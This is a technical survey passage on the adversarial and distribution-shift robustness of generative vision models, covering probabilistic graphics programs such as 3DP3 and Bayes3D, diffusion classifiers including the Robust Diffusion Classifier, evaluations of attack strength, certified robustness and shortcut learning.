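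3DP3 represents each object's shape as a grid of small cubes, which it learns from five synthetic images. It arranges the objects in a scene graph, a tree that records what rests on what. An object may have any pose, or one of its flat faces may touch a face of another object. If a box lies flat on a table, the program mainly has to find where on the table it lies and which way it points, so depth measurements of the table help to locate the box. The program also infers whether objects are in contact.

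To score a scene, 3DP3 converts the depth image into points in space and compares them with points on the rendered surfaces:

p(points | scene) = Πᵢ [ C/B + (1 − C) nᵢ / (K · 4πr³/3) ].

Here nᵢ is the number of rendered points within a distance r of the observed point i, K is the total number of rendered points, B is the volume of the scene, and C is the assumed share of outliers, which are points the scene does not explain.

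Suppose the scene fills a cubic metre, C is 0.1, r is 0.5 cm and there are 10,000 rendered points. An observed point with 20 rendered points nearby has a density of about 0.0034 per cubic centimetre, and a point with none has 0.0000001. The log-likelihood is therefore about 10 lower for the second point, whether it misses the surface by 1 cm or by 50 cm. The outlier term limits the effect of a stray measurement, much as the occlusion switch does in part models.

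Gothoskar and colleagues first tested 3DP3 on YCB-Video, which contains real scenes of 21 household objects. The search started from the estimates of DenseFusion, a neural network that also uses depth. It then moved objects slightly, aligned them with nearby points, and switched them from one support to another. The table shows how often the pose error was small enough, averaged over the 21 objects. Pose error is the average distance from points on the object in one pose, estimated or true, to the closest points on it in the other.

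| Largest error allowed | DenseFusion | 3DP3 without contacts | 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 69% | 80% | 82% |
| 1 cm | 87% | 93% | 94% |
| 2 cm | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The program mostly corrected errors of less than 2 cm by this measure. It raised accuracy within 1 cm from 56% to 96% for a bowl and from 33% to 71% for a large clamp. Some of the original estimates may have looked much worse than the distances suggest, because matching each point to the closest one understates the error when an object is flipped. The search also made some estimates worse. Accuracy within 0.5 cm fell from 91% to 81% for a can of tuna.

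The second test used 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints, and 3DP3 no longer started from DenseFusion's estimates. The table gives the average percentage of poses within 1 cm. Robust6D is another neural network that uses depth. The last row covers the four partly hidden objects and leaves out a cracker box that appears in all of those scenes, presumably as the object in front.

| Scene | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contacts | DenseFusion | Robust6D |
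|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object on a table | 100 | 100 | 55 | 25 |
| Two stacked objects | 91 | 88 | 48 | 22 |
| Object partly outside the picture | 82 | 81 | 15 | 2 |
| Object partly hidden by another | 60 | 54 | 41 | 12 |

3DP3's lead over DenseFusion is smallest when objects are occluded, and it varies by object. 3DP3 located 93% of occluded coffee cans, compared with 13% for DenseFusion, but DenseFusion did better on mustard bottles (95% to 84%) and sugar boxes (40% to 30%). 3DP3 also took about 20 times as long.

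### Depth, known shapes and physical constraints

Several factors other than generative modelling could explain these gains. Modelling contact between objects adds only about two points of accuracy within 0.5 cm on YCB-Video, and six on hidden objects in the synthetic scenes. Knowing the objects' shapes probably matters more. DenseFusion did poorly even with a single unobstructed object, which suggests that the new viewpoints or the synthetic images caused most of its errors. 3DP3 can render a known shape from any viewpoint, as NeMo does with its mesh.

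Both neural networks also received depth images, so access to depth alone does not distinguish the methods. But the likelihood in 3DP3 uses only depth, so unusual paint or lighting cannot affect it unless they disturb the sensor. Any method that ignored colour would share this advantage. The main comparisons do not show how much generation adds to ordinary geometric fitting, because they include no non-generative method that fits the same shapes to the same depth points.

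*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) removed the neural networks and made the search much faster. It assumes that every object rests directly on the table, so the program only has to find which of six faces is down and three numbers for each object, two for its position and one for its rotation. The program adds objects one at a time. At first it treats most depth points as outliers, and each new object explains some of them.

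For each object, Bayes3D searches from coarse to fine. With 64 possible values for each of the three numbers, there are 262,144 poses per face. Instead of scoring them all, the program can divide each range into four, score the resulting 64 regions, pick one, and divide that region again. Three rounds reach the same precision with 192 scores. An early round can discard the right region, so the program picks regions at random, with probability proportional to their scores, and keeps several candidate interpretations. A graphics processor can render 2,048 candidates at once.

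The evidence that Bayes3D is more robust than neural networks is limited. In one experiment, the models estimated the rotation of a mug, and in another they judged whether a hammer or a dumbbell stood behind a box. Bayes3D matched or beat small convolutional networks with far less training data, and its accuracy did not drop when poses were slightly altered. The networks were specially trained, had a few million weights, and were not the best pose estimators of the time.

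*3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2023) reintroduced colour by combining depth with neural features that indicate which part of an object's surface each pixel shows. On YCB-Video, the method was about as accurate as the best existing methods and made fewer large errors. But the neural features expose part of the likelihood to attack, as in the mesh models.

### Recent systems

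*Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to reconstruct a 3D object from one colour image. A generator turns latent variables into a picture of the object from a familiar viewpoint, and a second network converts that picture into a 3D model. The search begins with 600 combinations of latent variables and camera angle, adjusts them by gradient descent and gradually discards all but five. The second network receives only generated pictures that resemble its training data, so it never processes the unfamiliar input image.

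On photographs of fire hydrants, Infer3D did slightly worse from familiar viewpoints than Splatter Image, a network that reconstructs the object in a single pass. Infer3D scored 20.6 decibels and Splatter Image scored 21.5, where higher is better. From unfamiliar viewpoints, Infer3D scored 18.5 against Splatter Image's 15.7, so its squared error was a little over half as large. However, Infer3D's search also used the object's true depth. In a separate test without depth, it scored 17.5, so depth explains only part of the gain. A full search takes almost three minutes.

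There was a larger confound in the test where the system learned from synthetic cars and reconstructed real ones. Its average surface error was 0.131, compared with 0.219 for Splatter Image. But when Kiruga and colleagues gave Splatter Image the same kind of semantic features and an estimate of depth, its error fell to 0.152. These additions produced about three quarters of the improvement without any search. Two older methods that do search a generative model had errors of 0.387 and 0.491, so analysis by synthesis did not guarantee robustness here.

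*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) applies a probabilistic program to video, grouping moving points into small patches of matter and the patches into objects that move together. On 140 videos of rotating objects camouflaged against their background, it labelled 94% of pixels correctly, compared with 87% for FlowSAM, a trained network that also uses motion. Without depth estimates, it reached 89%. On ordinary videos it only matched a trained tracker, and it often loses objects that become completely hidden. Neural networks supply the motion and depth estimates for both kinds of video, so an attack on those networks could cause errors in GenMatter's output.

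Some systems now write the description of a scene without search. *Re-Thinking Inverse Graphics With Large Language Models* (Kulits, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to turn an image directly into code for Blender, a 3D graphics program. Training never compared a rendering with the image, yet the model recognised shapes under distribution shift far better than an earlier system built from several specialised networks. This is evidence that a compositional description can generalise well without generative inference. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) brings back the comparison with the image by having a vision-language model build the scene in stages and check each result visually.

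### Wrong models and failed searches

A probabilistic program can fail because its model is wrong or because its search misses the best explanation. Researchers who know the true scene can tell which happened by comparing its probability under the model with that of the scene the program chose. If the true scene is more probable, the search failed. Otherwise the model assigns the wrong scene a probability at least as high, and a longer search will not help.

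Bayes3D normally infers the noise level and the share of outliers from each image. When Gothoskar and colleagues instead fixed both at values too low for very noisy depth images of 19 objects, the program misclassified more of them. If the noise model is set for errors of about 1 mm and a measured point is off by 5 mm, that point lowers the log-likelihood by 5²/2, or 12.5, unless the outlier term limits the penalty. A wrong object that passes closer to a few noisy points can then score higher than the right one. Richardson and Weiss's Gaussian classes showed a similar sensitivity to noise even when the model was exactly right.

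Searches fail most often in cluttered scenes. In *Inverse Graphics with Probabilistic CAD Models*, Kulkarni, Mansinghka and colleagues (2014) estimated people's poses by fitting a jointed 3D body to the outlines in a photograph. Occlusion and clutter often got the search stuck, and sometimes it could continue only by changing many variables at once. They therefore used a discriminative pose detector to suggest complete poses, which made the search faster and more accurate over about 100 runs. The remaining errors were mostly in the arms, where the outlines, also produced by a learned model, were noisy.

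Metropolis-Hastings corrects for how it chooses its proposals, so it would eventually reach the right distribution despite bad ones, but in practice the search stops after a limited time. If an attacker fools the network that proposes poses, the likelihood can be used to reject the wrong poses but not to generate the right one. An attack can do more harm if a network also chooses the object types, as 3DP3 allows, because the search then changes only poses and contacts and cannot correct a bowl misclassified as a mug.

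### Differentiating through inference

An attacker with full knowledge of such a program would want the gradient of its conclusions with respect to the image. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, built a programming language that computes it. They explain the idea with a thermometer. Summer temperatures in San Francisco average 70 °F with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2. Given a reading M, the best estimate of the true temperature is

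(25M + 4 × 70) / 29.

A reading of 100 therefore gives an estimate of 95.9. Working backwards, we find that an estimate of 100 requires a reading of 104.8. An attacker does the same kind of thing by choosing the observation that leads to a desired conclusion.

Images have no such formula, so the program has to draw samples. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the probability distribution as a landscape and simulates a particle rolling through it. Every step of the simulation is smooth except the one that accepts or rejects each sample. Chandra and colleagues removed that step so the gradient can pass through the whole simulation, but this introduces a slight bias. To save memory, they run the simulation backwards to recover intermediate values instead of storing them. The method does not yet handle discrete choices, so it does not apply directly to the captcha program or to the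 contacts in 3DP3.

To create illusions for people, they wrote small models of human perception and searched for scenes that each model would misinterpret. The first model infers the colours of two kinds of eraser and of the light falling on them. A white eraser under orange light can look identical to an orange eraser under white light, so the model's inference depends on which lights and colours are common. They searched for the lighting and true colours that would make the inferred colours as wrong as possible.

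Chandra and colleagues showed six of the resulting images to 60 people and kept the responses of the 35 who passed attention checks. People reported similar colours for ordinary images but widely varying colours for the optimised ones. The researchers expected this, because people differ in their assumptions about lighting, while the model has only one set. But the variation also means that the model did not predict a particular mistake that everyone would make.

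A second model produced pictures of two tables that seem to be stacked but are far apart. A third produced faces whose expression seems to change when the light moves to the opposite side. The researchers found only about 10 of 100 face searches convincing. Most of the others failed because the model inferred expressions under strange lighting more reliably than people do.

### Whether a shared illusion is a failure

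GenMatter offers a more direct comparison with people. In one experiment, 150 people watched moving dots and judged whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. Across 27 displays, the model's accuracy correlated closely with theirs (r² = 0.86), while FlowSAM's results were almost unrelated to theirs (r² = 0.04). In one display, which showed an object sliding slowly, 84% of people wrongly judged that the two dots belonged together, and the model made the same error in 88% of its runs.

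Shared mistakes like this suggest that a model uses similar information in a similar way. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) makes the same argument about people. Shadows make some flat pictures seem to float, which is hard to explain unless people try to infer a 3D scene.

When a model makes the same mistake as people, whether it has failed depends on how the correct answer is defined. Human judgment is the standard for handwritten digits, so a model that misreads an altered digit as people do has not failed. But the distance to a table is a physical fact, so a robot that misjudges it and reaches for the wrong place has made an error, even if most people would have made the same one.

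Some of these errors are unavoidable with only a single image. If two scenes produce the same pixels, a system's best guess is the more common one, which will be wrong whenever the less common one occurs. The system can still report that the image is ambiguous, or move the camera to get another view. A probabilistic program can report ambiguity well because it can return several explanations with their probabilities. The illusions of Chandra and colleagues show a limit to this, because they cause a model to assign high probability to the wrong explanation.

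### The missing attack tests

There appears to be no standard adversarial evaluation of a probabilistic graphics program. Chandra and colleagues come closest, but they changed the scene itself, set no limit on the change and measured the effect on people.

The tools for such tests exist. *RenderBender* (2024) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering against neural networks. In one, a standard network misclassified objects in 97% of possible poses, although it recognised the same objects in their usual poses. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) places an object on a disc with an optimised symmetrical pattern, which disrupts networks that estimate the camera's position. The attack also works with real discs.

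A printed pattern would probably not affect Bayes3D, because its likelihood uses only depth. An attacker would have to change the depth measurements or the physical objects. As with the mesh models, the attacker could try to make the measurements match a rendering of a wrong scene. But the outlier term limits how much each altered point can shift the comparison, so the attacker would have to change many points. The version of 3DP3 that starts from DenseFusion is easier to attack, since a pattern that misleads the network could start the search in the wrong place.

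## Diffusion models as classifiers under attack

Unlike probabilistic programs, diffusion classifiers, which are generative but not compositional, have been tested against standard adversarial attacks. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, diffusion classifiers did much better than HybViT, JEM and the score-based classifier.

### Choosing a label by removing noise

During training, a diffusion model receives a photograph with random noise of known strength added and learns to predict that noise. Many diffusion models also receive the photograph's label. The label "cat" implies fur and whiskers under the noise, so the model should predict the noise in a photograph of a cat more accurately with that label than with the label "truck".

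Chen and colleagues use this difference to classify an image x:

1. Add random noise ε to the image to get x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε. Here t is the noise level, α_t sets how much of the image remains, and σ_t sets how much noise it receives.
2. Run the network on x_t with a candidate label y to obtain its prediction of the noise, ε̂(x_t, t, y).
3. Compute the squared distance between the prediction and the real noise.
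4. Repeat at every noise level and average the results, with a weight w_t for each level.
5. Do the same for every other label, and choose the label with the smallest average error.

Writing E(x, y) for the average error, the label probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ_c exp(−E(x, c)),

where the sum runs over all labels. If the error is 40 for "cat", 42 for "dog" and much higher for everything else, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

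This is Bayes' rule with an ELBO in place of the log-likelihood. For a diffusion model the bound takes the form

log p(x|y) ≥ −E(x, y) + C,

where C is a small constant. The classifier treats all labels as equally common and assumes that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is negligible for each of them. The score-based classifier does without the bound and computes the likelihood itself, yet it misclassified every image under attack. A more exact likelihood is therefore unlikely to be what makes diffusion classifiers harder to fool.

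Using fewer noise levels makes the classifier faster but can make it less robust. When Chen and colleagues used only some of the levels, accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell considerably. Tests on ordinary images alone can therefore miss the loss of robustness.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

On attacked images, the trained network's denoising errors were much larger than those of an ideal model. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack moves images to places where the network estimates likelihoods badly, or where the ELBO is a poor substitute for them. Moving the image back would help, but the obvious way to do so, lowering the error under the right label, requires knowing the label. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) uses the network without a label instead, so that a lower error means a higher p(x):

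1. Start from the image as it arrives.
2. Pick one noise level at random and add one draw of noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the label-free error with respect to the pixels, and move the image a step in the direction that lowers the error. Part of each step carries over into the next, as momentum.
4. If any pixel value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, return it to the edge of that range.
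5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved five times.
6. Classify the adjusted image with the diffusion classifier.

JEM adjusts its input in a similar way. The limit in step 4 is a compromise, because a very small adjustment cannot undo the attack and a very large one may turn the image into another class. As Chen and colleagues raised the limit, robust accuracy on 100 test images rose and then fell.

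Step 6 is slow because it runs the network once for every label at every noise level. Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that it predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. With ordinary diffusion training, this version classified only 60% of images correctly, because its predictions for different labels were almost the same. Training it to copy the original network's predictions fixed this. The change cut the time per image from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds but lowered robust accuracy under L-infinity attack from 80.07% to 75.67%, the figure they report as their headline result.

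The tests used 512 CIFAR-10 images, with AutoAttack for the L-infinity and L2 limits. The table also includes StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly by shifting pixels instead of changing their values. The third row gives results for an ordinary discriminative network whose input first goes through the likelihood-raising stage (steps 1 to 5).

| Model | No attack | L-infinity up to 8/255 | L2 up to 0.5 | StAdv | Seconds per image |
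|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 0.01 |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood-raising stage and ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 | 0.10 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 | 9.76 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 1.43 |

Raising an image's likelihood before classifying it more than doubles the diffusion classifier's accuracy under L-infinity attack. With this step, RDC leads the network adversarially trained for L-infinity by 4.77 points, or about 24 of the 512 images, but trails it by 3.5 points on ordinary images. Under L2 attack, the network trained for L2 still does better than RDC. However, RDC does well under both kinds of attack without training on either. It leads the L-infinity network by 12.30 points under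 L2 attack, and the L2 network by 22.35 points under L-infinity attack.

RDC's lead varied on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network kept 42.67%, but the test used only 128 images. On 256 ImageNet photographs in nine broad categories, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, RDC led by 58.40% to 56.64%, a difference of four or five photographs.

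### A classifier that has seen the test images

The plain classifier may have scored 35.94% because comparing denoising errors is a fragile way to choose a label, or just because the trained network is imperfect. To find out which, Chen and colleagues worked out what a perfect diffusion model would do.

For a finite collection of images, the noise prediction with the smallest possible error has an exact formula, so no training is necessary. Substituting it into the classifier gives each label the score

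score(y) = −average of (α_t/σ_t²) · ‖ Σᵢ sᵢ (x − xᵢ) ‖²,

where the xᵢ are the images of class y in the collection and the average is over noise levels and draws of noise. The weights sᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the images closest to x. In other words, the classifier measures how far x is from a blend of similar images in each class. At low noise levels, which count most, the blend consists almost entirely of the nearest image.

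This idealised classifier kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack, at both the L-infinity limit of 8/255 and the L2 limit of 0.5. But its collection contained the test images as well as the training images, with their correct labels. An L-infinity change of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74. If every image of another class is much further away than that, the classifier can succeed just by finding the original image and returning its stored label.

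The result shows that choosing a label by denoising error need not be fragile, and it gave Chen and colleagues the benchmark that led to RDC. But it doesn't support their suggestion that an accurate model of photographs would be robust. A diffusion model that is perfect for a finite collection can only generate images from that collection, while a useful one has to assign sensible likelihoods to new photographs. Without the test images, the same formula would compare each new photograph with the training images by pixel distance, a poor way to recognise photographs. Richardson and Weiss also proved that arbitrarily small changes can fool even a classifier that uses the true likelihoods.

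### How strong the attacks were

The plain diffusion classifier is relatively easy to test properly because AutoAttack can compute its gradients directly, and they are neither unusually small nor very random. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly computed the gradient for the same image, the results pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The 35.94% estimate is therefore fairly credible, although a better attack could still lower it.

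RDC is harder to attack because its likelihood-raising stage itself follows a gradient. An exact attack has to differentiate through that gradient, which requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which here treats the adjusted image as if it were the original when computing gradients. To check this approximation, they ran an exact attack on a version of RDC that moves the image once instead of five times. Accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA, so they concluded that BPDA was sufficient.

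The check is too limited to support that conclusion. A single step changes the image less than five do, so ignoring it should introduce less error into the gradient. The close match with one step is therefore weak evidence about the five-step model, which scored 75.67%. The version attacked with exact gradients did slightly worse than the adversarially trained network's 70.90%, so RDC's lead depends entirely on the five-step model, which nobody has tested with exact gradients.

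Chen and colleagues also tried other attacks, but these add less support than one would expect from their number. One searched for wrong answers on images that already had a low label-free error, which the likelihood-raising stage might leave unchanged. It was weaker than BPDA, leaving 77.54% accuracy. Another adapted the feature-matching attack that had defeated GBZ, by giving an image the class scores of an image from another class. RDC kept 90.04% accuracy, slightly more than its 89.85% without any attack, so this attack evidently did not work. Averaging gradients over several random runs made no difference on 64 images, which suggests that randomness was not the main obstacle for BPDA.

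The StAdv results have a similar problem. The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% both with and without the attack, so StAdv apparently never changed a correct answer. Bending the image may be harmless to a diffusion classifier, but a badly tuned attack would also fail on every image, and the same classifier loses most of its accuracy to small L-infinity changes. Raising the limit until StAdv succeeded would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues report that their methods beat earlier ones by more than 30 points on average, but this average includes StAdv. Over L-infinity and L2 alone, RDC averages 78.85% and the network adversarially trained for L-infinity averages 70.32%.

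RDC would not qualify for RobustBench, a standard ranking of robust image classifiers, because it uses randomness and runs an optimisation for each image. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that RobustBench excludes defences that do either, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation.

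### Later attacks

No one appears to have published an independent attack on the complete RDC. The closest is *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, which attacked RDC's likelihood-raising stage in front of an ordinary network, the combination in the third row of the table. The test used CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, half the usual one. BPDA, which ignored the adjustment of the image when computing gradients, left 69.57% accuracy. PGD with gradients through the whole process left 40.55%, so BPDA had overstated robustness by about 29 points.

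The stage is also random, so an attacker can submit the same image several times, as with GBZ. When Wang and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the model classified it correctly on all ten attempts, accuracy under PGD fell to 20.90%. Without an attack, accuracy was 74.61% by this standard, compared with an average of 87.77% over the attempts.

These figures also cast doubt on an odd result from the original tests. Chen and colleagues compared two forms of the likelihood-raising stage in front of an ordinary network. One averaged the gradient over all noise levels and kept 2.34% accuracy under BPDA. The other used one random level per step, which gives the same error on average, and kept 71.68%. They attributed the difference to smoothing from the extra randomness, but DiffHammer's results suggest that much of the difference came from BPDA's weakness. The complete RDC depends less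 on this choice. Its slower version, which runs the network separately for each label, scored 73.24% with averaging and 80.07% with random levels.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also doubt BPDA, listing it as ineffective against defences that clean an image with a diffusion model. *CLIPure* (2025) describes a related defence, which raises the likelihood of an image's features instead of its pixels. The gradient attacks in earlier tests had left out second derivatives, so the evaluation added Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack reduced one variant to 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

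None of this shows how far RDC's accuracy would fall under an exact attack. In DiffHammer, the likelihood-raising stage was followed by a discriminative network that was easy to fool, whereas RDC uses a diffusion classifier that withstands some attacks on its own. If an attacker could completely cancel out the adjustment, RDC's accuracy would presumably fall to about the plain diffusion classifier's 36%.

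Researchers disagree about whether the diffusion network is itself a weak point. Chen and colleagues attacked DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images for an ordinary classifier. They found that the attack could not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class, and they blamed the classifier for the errors. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue instead that an attack with accurate gradients acts mainly on the diffusion network, steering it towards images that the classifier will get wrong. If they are right, dropping the discriminative classifier would still leave the diffusion network open to attack. But their experiments concern cleaning rather than classification, so they are only indirect evidence against RDC.

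Other favourable results come from researchers' tests of their own defences. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) turns Stable Diffusion 2.0, a large text-to-image model, into a CIFAR-10 classifier and trains it further on attacked images with their correct labels. Under AutoAttack, the classifier kept 82.81% accuracy with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 86.05% with an L2 limit of 0.05. These figures are suspiciously close. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows an L2 change of about 2.8 on a CIFAR-10 image, some 55 times the L2 limit, yet accuracy was only about three points lower, probably because the gradients were of little use to the attack.

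*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that a new training method makes a diffusion classifier more accurate under three attacks, including Square Attack. But the classifier uses a single noise level, and Chen and colleagues had found that diffusion classifiers are less robust when they use fewer levels.

Using only a diffusion model's learned features takes less computation. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small discriminative classifier on these features and reports good robustness without adversarial training. When Huang and colleagues tested this approach with EOT, which averages out the randomness, accuracy dropped substantially. In a separate experiment, they fixed the noise so that randomness could not inflate the measured robustness. The features then resisted small perturbations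 better than those of an ordinary network but needed adversarial training to be competitive. Training on denoising evidently produces somewhat more robust features, but they are far less robust than RDC's headline figure would suggest.

### Guarantees from averaging over noise

A robustness certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives two kinds of certificate for diffusion classifiers.

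The simpler one uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the constant is L, an L2 change of size δ in the image changes the output by at most Lδ. Neural networks generally have no useful limit of this kind, since a tiny change to the input can alter the output a lot. But a diffusion classifier averages over noisy copies of the image. If two images differ by much less than the noise, the distributions of their noisy copies are nearly the same, so any bounded quantity must have nearly the same average for both.

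Chen and colleagues prove that this gives a guaranteed L2 radius of

R = √2 · T · (p_A − p_B) / [ (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · Σ w_t/σ_t ],

where p_A is the probability of the chosen label, p_B that of the runner-up, T the number of noise levels and D the number of pixel values. With their settings, R is about 0.39 × (p_A − p_B). An image with probabilities of 70% and 30% is therefore safe from any change smaller than about 0.16. The average radius in practice was also 0.156, and 0.39 is the most the formula can give. It assumes that the output changes at its maximum rate all the way from the original image to the altered one, which makes the guarantee very cautious.

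The proof also suggests that averaging over noise helps the diffusion classifier resist attacks that defeat the score-based one, which computes each likelihood along a single smooth path without averaging. But averaging is not sufficient, because the network that Chen and colleagues trained with the usual classification loss also chose labels by denoising error and had no robustness.

Larger guarantees come from randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The guaranteed L2 radius is

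R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

where p_A and p_B are now the shares of copies that receive the most common label and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With 99% and 1% it is 1.16. Since the shares come from a finite sample, the calculation uses cautious estimates of them, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

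A plain diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so it does badly on these noisy copies. Chen and colleagues solved this by deriving an ELBO for images that already contain noise. In the better of their two versions, the network first estimates the clean image without using a label. It then makes further estimates under each label, from copies with even more noise, and the classifier outputs the label whose estimates are closest to the first one.

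The certification tests used 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from ImageNet, with the ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. DensePure, the earlier method in the table, removes the noise with a diffusion model and then applies a discriminative classifier. The figures show the percentage of images that are labelled correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation up to the stated L2 size.

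| Data and method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| ImageNet, diffusion classifier | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |

The comparison with DensePure helps separate the effect of the generative classifier from that of smoothing, since both methods use smoothing and a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, choosing the label generatively adds about six points at the smaller perturbation sizes and less than one at 1.0, even though DensePure's classifier was trained on extra data. On ImageNet the gain is larger, but part of it comes from better recognition in general. Without any perturbation, the diffusion classifier in its most accurate setting classified 54.4% of images correctly, compared with 37.7% for DensePure.

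The certified accuracy of 70.7% at an L2 size of 0.5 is the firmest evidence so far that a generative classifier can be robust on photographs. An adversarially trained network scores higher under attack, at 84.77%, but unlike the certified figure, that score could fall under a stronger attack.

But the certificates do not confirm RDC's 75.67%. They apply to a different classifier, which votes over noisy copies and has no likelihood-raising stage. They also cover much smaller perturbations. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 protects a CIFAR-10 image against L-infinity changes of only about 2/255, and a radius of 1.0 against less than 5/255. Protection at 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

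The guarantees also require an extremely large amount of computation. Chen and colleagues put the number of network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image at 10⁸ with 100 noise levels and 10⁹ with 1,000, the setting used for the CIFAR-10 figures above. But multiplying 10,000 noisy copies by ten labels and the number of levels gives a tenth of those totals, 10⁷ and 10⁸. To label an image, an ordinary network needs one evaluation, while RDC needs one for each of its five adjustments and one for each noise level. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a fast way to clean images with a diffusion model, estimates that RDC takes several hundred times as much computation as cleaning in a single step.

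Some of the computation is avoidable. Much of the variation in denoising error comes from the particular noise the classifier draws. When Chen and colleagues gave every label the same noisy images, this variation affected all labels alike, and as few as eight noise levels were enough to preserve accuracy. For ImageNet, they also ruled out unlikely classes quickly and compared only the remaining ones in detail. Together these changes cut the computation by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. On ImageNet, they still had to limit themselves to 1,000 noisy copies of each image, a tenth of what earlier methods used.

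## Shortcuts and natural distribution shift

The guarantees for diffusion classifiers cover only changes that are barely visible. Whether a model stays accurate under a larger natural change, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, depends mostly on which features it learned to use.

### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

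Test images from the same source as the training images cannot reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Either shape or position was enough to classify every training picture, so nothing in the data favoured using shape, as the researchers intended.

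A discriminative network can also stop learning too early. Suppose that 95 of 100 training photographs show water birds over water or land birds over land, and that the network already uses the background to classify every photograph with 99% confidence. With the usual loss, the gradient each photograph contributes at the network's output is proportional to one minus the probability of the right label. The 95 typical photographs contribute 0.01 each, or about 1 in total, and the five exceptions contribute 0.99 each, or about 5. The network can remove most of this total by memorising the five exceptions, and the remaining gradient then does little to teach it what a water bird looks like.

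A generative model of water birds has to predict the pixels of both the bird and the water, so its loss stays high until it does. Li, Kumar and Pathak expect this to help against shortcuts, but they note that learning about a feature is different from relying on it. Bayes' rule combines the evidence from the bird and the background in whatever proportion the learned likelihoods imply.

### Five tests of natural shift

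Li, Kumar and Pathak tested the idea on four image datasets and one text dataset. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which usually match the bird's habitat. CelebA contains portraits, with very few blond men. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. CivilComments contains online comments that a model has to label as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

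For images, they used a diffusion classifier, which picks the label with the smallest denoising error. (Their printed log-likelihood formula omits the minus sign before the error, but their procedure is right.) For text, they used an autoregressive language model, which predicts a comment word by word given a label. They chose all training settings by accuracy on ordinary data, since in practice nobody knows in advance which shift will occur.

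The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and then on shifted data. The second figure is worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon17, where it is accuracy on slides from the new hospital. The middle column shows whichever of three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts did best on the shifted data.

| Dataset | Standard discriminative | Best discriminative method against shortcuts | Generative |
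|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
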